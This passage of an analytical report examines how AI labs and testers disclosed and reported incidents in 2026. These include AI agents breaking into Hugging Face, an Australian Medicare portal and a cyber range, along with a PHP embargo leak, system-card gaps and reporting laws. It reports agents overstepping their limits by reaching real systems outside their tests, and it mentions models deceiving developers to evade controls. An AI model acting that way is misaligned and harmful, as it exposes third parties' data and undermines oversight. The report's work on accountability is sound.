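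The PHP vulnerabilities stayed secret for about ten weeks. Around 19 October, rumours appeared on social media. Calif then mistakenly published a video of a working attack, and copies circulated after it deleted the original. Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* describes someone who broke the agreement to stay silent until a set date (the embargo) without knowing it existed. *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the leak came a day before the planned announcement.

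The Foundation brought the release forward by a day, to 21 October, but still needed time to package the fix. Early that morning, before the official release, Chainguard published the fix. The company, which distributes secured versions of software, had received an advance copy so that its customers could update as soon as the embargo ended. Attackers could now study the fix while almost everyone else waited for it.

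Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said reports of attacks justified the early release. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, replied that the reports did not hold up. However, InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempted attack four days before the fixes, which would be before the rumours spread. If so, at least one attacker already knew something, and Lorenc's concern was reasonable. The early release still protected Chainguard's customers while putting other PHP users at greater risk.

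Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on the day of the release. Operators had to work out whether they used PHP, where to get the update and whether it had installed properly. Five days later, SC Media UK reported successful attacks on a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but no mass exploitation. Much of the disruption would have happened anyway, because a flaw this serious always means an emergency update. The leak made it worse because operators lost a day of preparation and attackers could start before most users had a fix.

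The case partly supports both sides of the argument about deadlines. At least four organisations found the same flaws, so relying on secrecy for long was risky. But the repair took 71 days even though it was a top priority. A strict 30-day deadline would have made the flaws public on 10 September, and a 60-day deadline on 10 October, both before a fix was available. Anthropic's policy allows more time for exceptionally complex repairs. Project Zero also allows exceptions but has granted only five in 12 years. I think both will need to make exceptions more often if they keep to 30 days.

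Even a perfectly timed patch would not have reached everyone. Greig cites a count of 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 (15%) of which had versions too old to receive the patch.

### What labs publish about test results

The public is usually the last to see a lab's results. At OpenAI, an internal committee considers them before release. Government testers may have the model by then, and they share their findings with the developer. Everyone else first sees the results in the system card, which for GPT-6 Astra came out on release day.

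Astra's card is detailed enough to show how well the model did. But without cyber thresholds, readers can't reconstruct OpenAI's decision to class the model as Critical.

The cards for Astra and Claude Mythos 5 both report ExploitBench scores. Astra's results count the best of five attempts, so the scores are comparable only if Anthropic did the same.

System cards also cover behaviour. Anthropic says its earlier cards had described both of the model faults it later blamed for the summer's incidents, so a careful reader could have known about them before July. In June, readers of the Mythos 5 card could not have learned that Claude models had already broken into real systems during tests, because Anthropic did not know it yet. When a lab discovers something new about old tests, it should correct any published card that the discovery makes out of date.

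UK AISI often gives more detail about its method, including the number of attempts and the token budget behind its range results. The American centre's silence is a serious loss because its classified tests may cover abilities that AISI does not examine.

Labs have good reason to withhold the test tasks, the details of unpatched flaws and which jailbreaks nearly worked. That reasoning doesn't apply to the number of runs, the token budget, the scoring rule or the score that would have triggered stronger safeguards. An attacker gains almost nothing from knowing these, and outsiders can't judge the result without them.

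Withholding information can also serve the lab's own interests, because a vague result is harder to criticise. A lab can address this by stating what kind of information it has left out and why, and by letting an outside reviewer read the full version. The reviewer could then say whether the omitted material would change the conclusion, as METR and Redwood's investigators did for their report on the Hugging Face attack.

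### How quickly labs reported incidents

When an agent breaks into a real system, the system's owner needs to know quickly to replace stolen passwords and look for further damage. The labs and AISI differed widely in how soon they told anyone.

| Incident in 2026 | When it happened | Discovery by the lab or tester | First notice to others | Public announcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face, 20 July | 21 July |
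| Anthropic's first three incidents | From April | 24 July | Irregular and the victims, 27 July | 30 July |
| AISI's cyber range | 25–28 July | 28 July | OpenAI, 3 August | 4 August |
| OpenAI agent at the Medicare portal | 18 June | Mid-August | Services Australia, 10 September | By 24 September |

Anthropic took three days to contact the affected organisations, and OpenAI learned of its model's part in the AISI incident six days after AISI stopped the runs. Notification took much longer in the Medicare case.

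Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that an OpenAI agent entered the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and accessed both public and non-public files. Four government systems were involved, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws on reports by the Guardian and TechCrunch.

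After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI reviewed old training and evaluation runs and noticed the activity. It then waited nearly four weeks before sending a five-paragraph email to a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. The email was sent 84 days after the breach.

The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that this had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). OpenAI said it had wanted to give the agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete, but accepted that it should have shared early findings sooner. The owner of a breached system can start protecting it with much less than a full account, so OpenAI could have sent a two-line warning in August and the details later.

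The Australian side was slow too. Staff read the email on 11 September, told the country's cyber security agency on the 15th and first asked OpenAI for details on the 22nd. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) also describes delays in Canberra. A phone call to the security agency would probably have got a faster response than an email to a general address.

Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026) reports officials as saying that the agent was doing a health research task, so the breach does not seem to have arisen in a hacking test. OpenAI found the breach among training and evaluation runs, so it probably happened during training or evaluation. Labs that search only their cyber evaluations for incidents could miss cases like this one.

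Labs usually withhold the names of affected organisations. Anthropic said it released only one transcript at first in order to keep those names private. This is reasonable, because naming a company with weak security may attract more attackers. But anonymity also made it hard to see that several labs' models had probably attacked the same organisation through Irregular's test. If labs gave the names in confidence to one body, it could count the victims accurately without exposing them.

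### Promises made after the incidents

The labs and testers made several public commitments in the summer. The table gives what is known of each by early December.

| Promise | When made | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: a technical report on the Hugging Face attack | July | Kept on 26 August |
| Anthropic: a lightly redacted transcript of the run that published malicious software, within a week | 30 July | Unconfirmed |
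| Anthropic: an outside review by METR | 30 July | Still a plan on 31 August, completion unconfirmed |
| OpenAI: a meeting of AI institutes, evaluators and other labs "in the coming weeks" | 4 August | Unconfirmed |
| Irregular: a white paper on running cyber tests safely | Announced by OpenAI on 4 August | Unconfirmed |
| AISI: an outside review of its incident | After the July incident | Unconfirmed |
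| Anthropic: its own in-depth analysis | 31 August | Kept in September |

An unconfirmed promise has not necessarily been broken. Labs and evaluators could easily have met in private, for instance. AISI published its own investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in October, and Irregular published an account of its incidents in August, but neither is the promised document listed in the table.

The two commitments confirmed as kept were for reports that the labs wrote themselves. Outside reviews take longer because the lab and the reviewers have to agree on access and on what the reviewers may publish. Anthropic's proposed terms would let METR read all the transcripts and run the models involved, whereas the investigators at OpenAI could not query the model that had led the attack.

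Only Anthropic's promise of a transcript had a fixed date, so it is hard to say when the other promises become overdue. A lab could fix this by setting a date and posting a short notice when it finishes the work or misses the date.

### What the law requires

Reporting is no longer entirely voluntary. These are the main rules written for developers of advanced AI:

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What developers must report | Deadline |
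|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | Enforceable against general-purpose models since August | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches under the code | Five days for a cybersecurity breach, two to 15 days for other incidents |
| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | In force since January | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
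| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Safety incidents | 72 hours |

OpenAI's delay of nearly four weeks over Medicare would have exceeded every deadline in the table. But the deadlines apply only to incidents that meet the legal definition, and California's narrow definition mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm. It also includes a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only if this substantially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour. A break-in that exposes data but injures nobody would probably not qualify.

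These duties also cover only reports to regulators, so a lab could meet them in full without telling the owner of a breached system, unless another law, such as one on data protection, required it to. A rule requiring agent developers to warn affected organisations promptly would have helped Services Australia more than a confidential report to an office in California.

The EU may be the first to test its powers. The Next Web reported that by mid-October the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. Bloomberg reported on 4 December, in a story carried by Reuters, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

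Some lawyers argue that the incidents fall outside the AI Act, which exempts models developed solely for scientific research, and research and testing done before a model goes on the market. The argument is strongest for the internal model that led the attack on Hugging Face, since OpenAI never meant to release it. It is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the same attack, because OpenAI sells that model, although the tested version had reduced safeguards.

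The Act's exemption for testing does not cover "testing in real world conditions". That phrase seems to refer to planned trials, so a lawyer for OpenAI could argue that the exemption still applies because nobody planned a trial on Hugging Face. The Commission could answer that the exemption is meant for testing that stays in the laboratory. I find the second reading more sensible, because the first would give a lab more protection when it loses control of a test than when it deliberately runs one in public. But the wording allows both readings, and a court may have to decide.

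American legislators face a similar choice with the proposed AI Kill Switch bill, which exempts structured testing. Some exemption is reasonable, since testers need to provoke dangerous behaviour in a sandbox without treating every success as an emergency. The exemption should end when an agent reaches a system outside the test, because that system's owner needs a warning whether the agent came from a test or a product.
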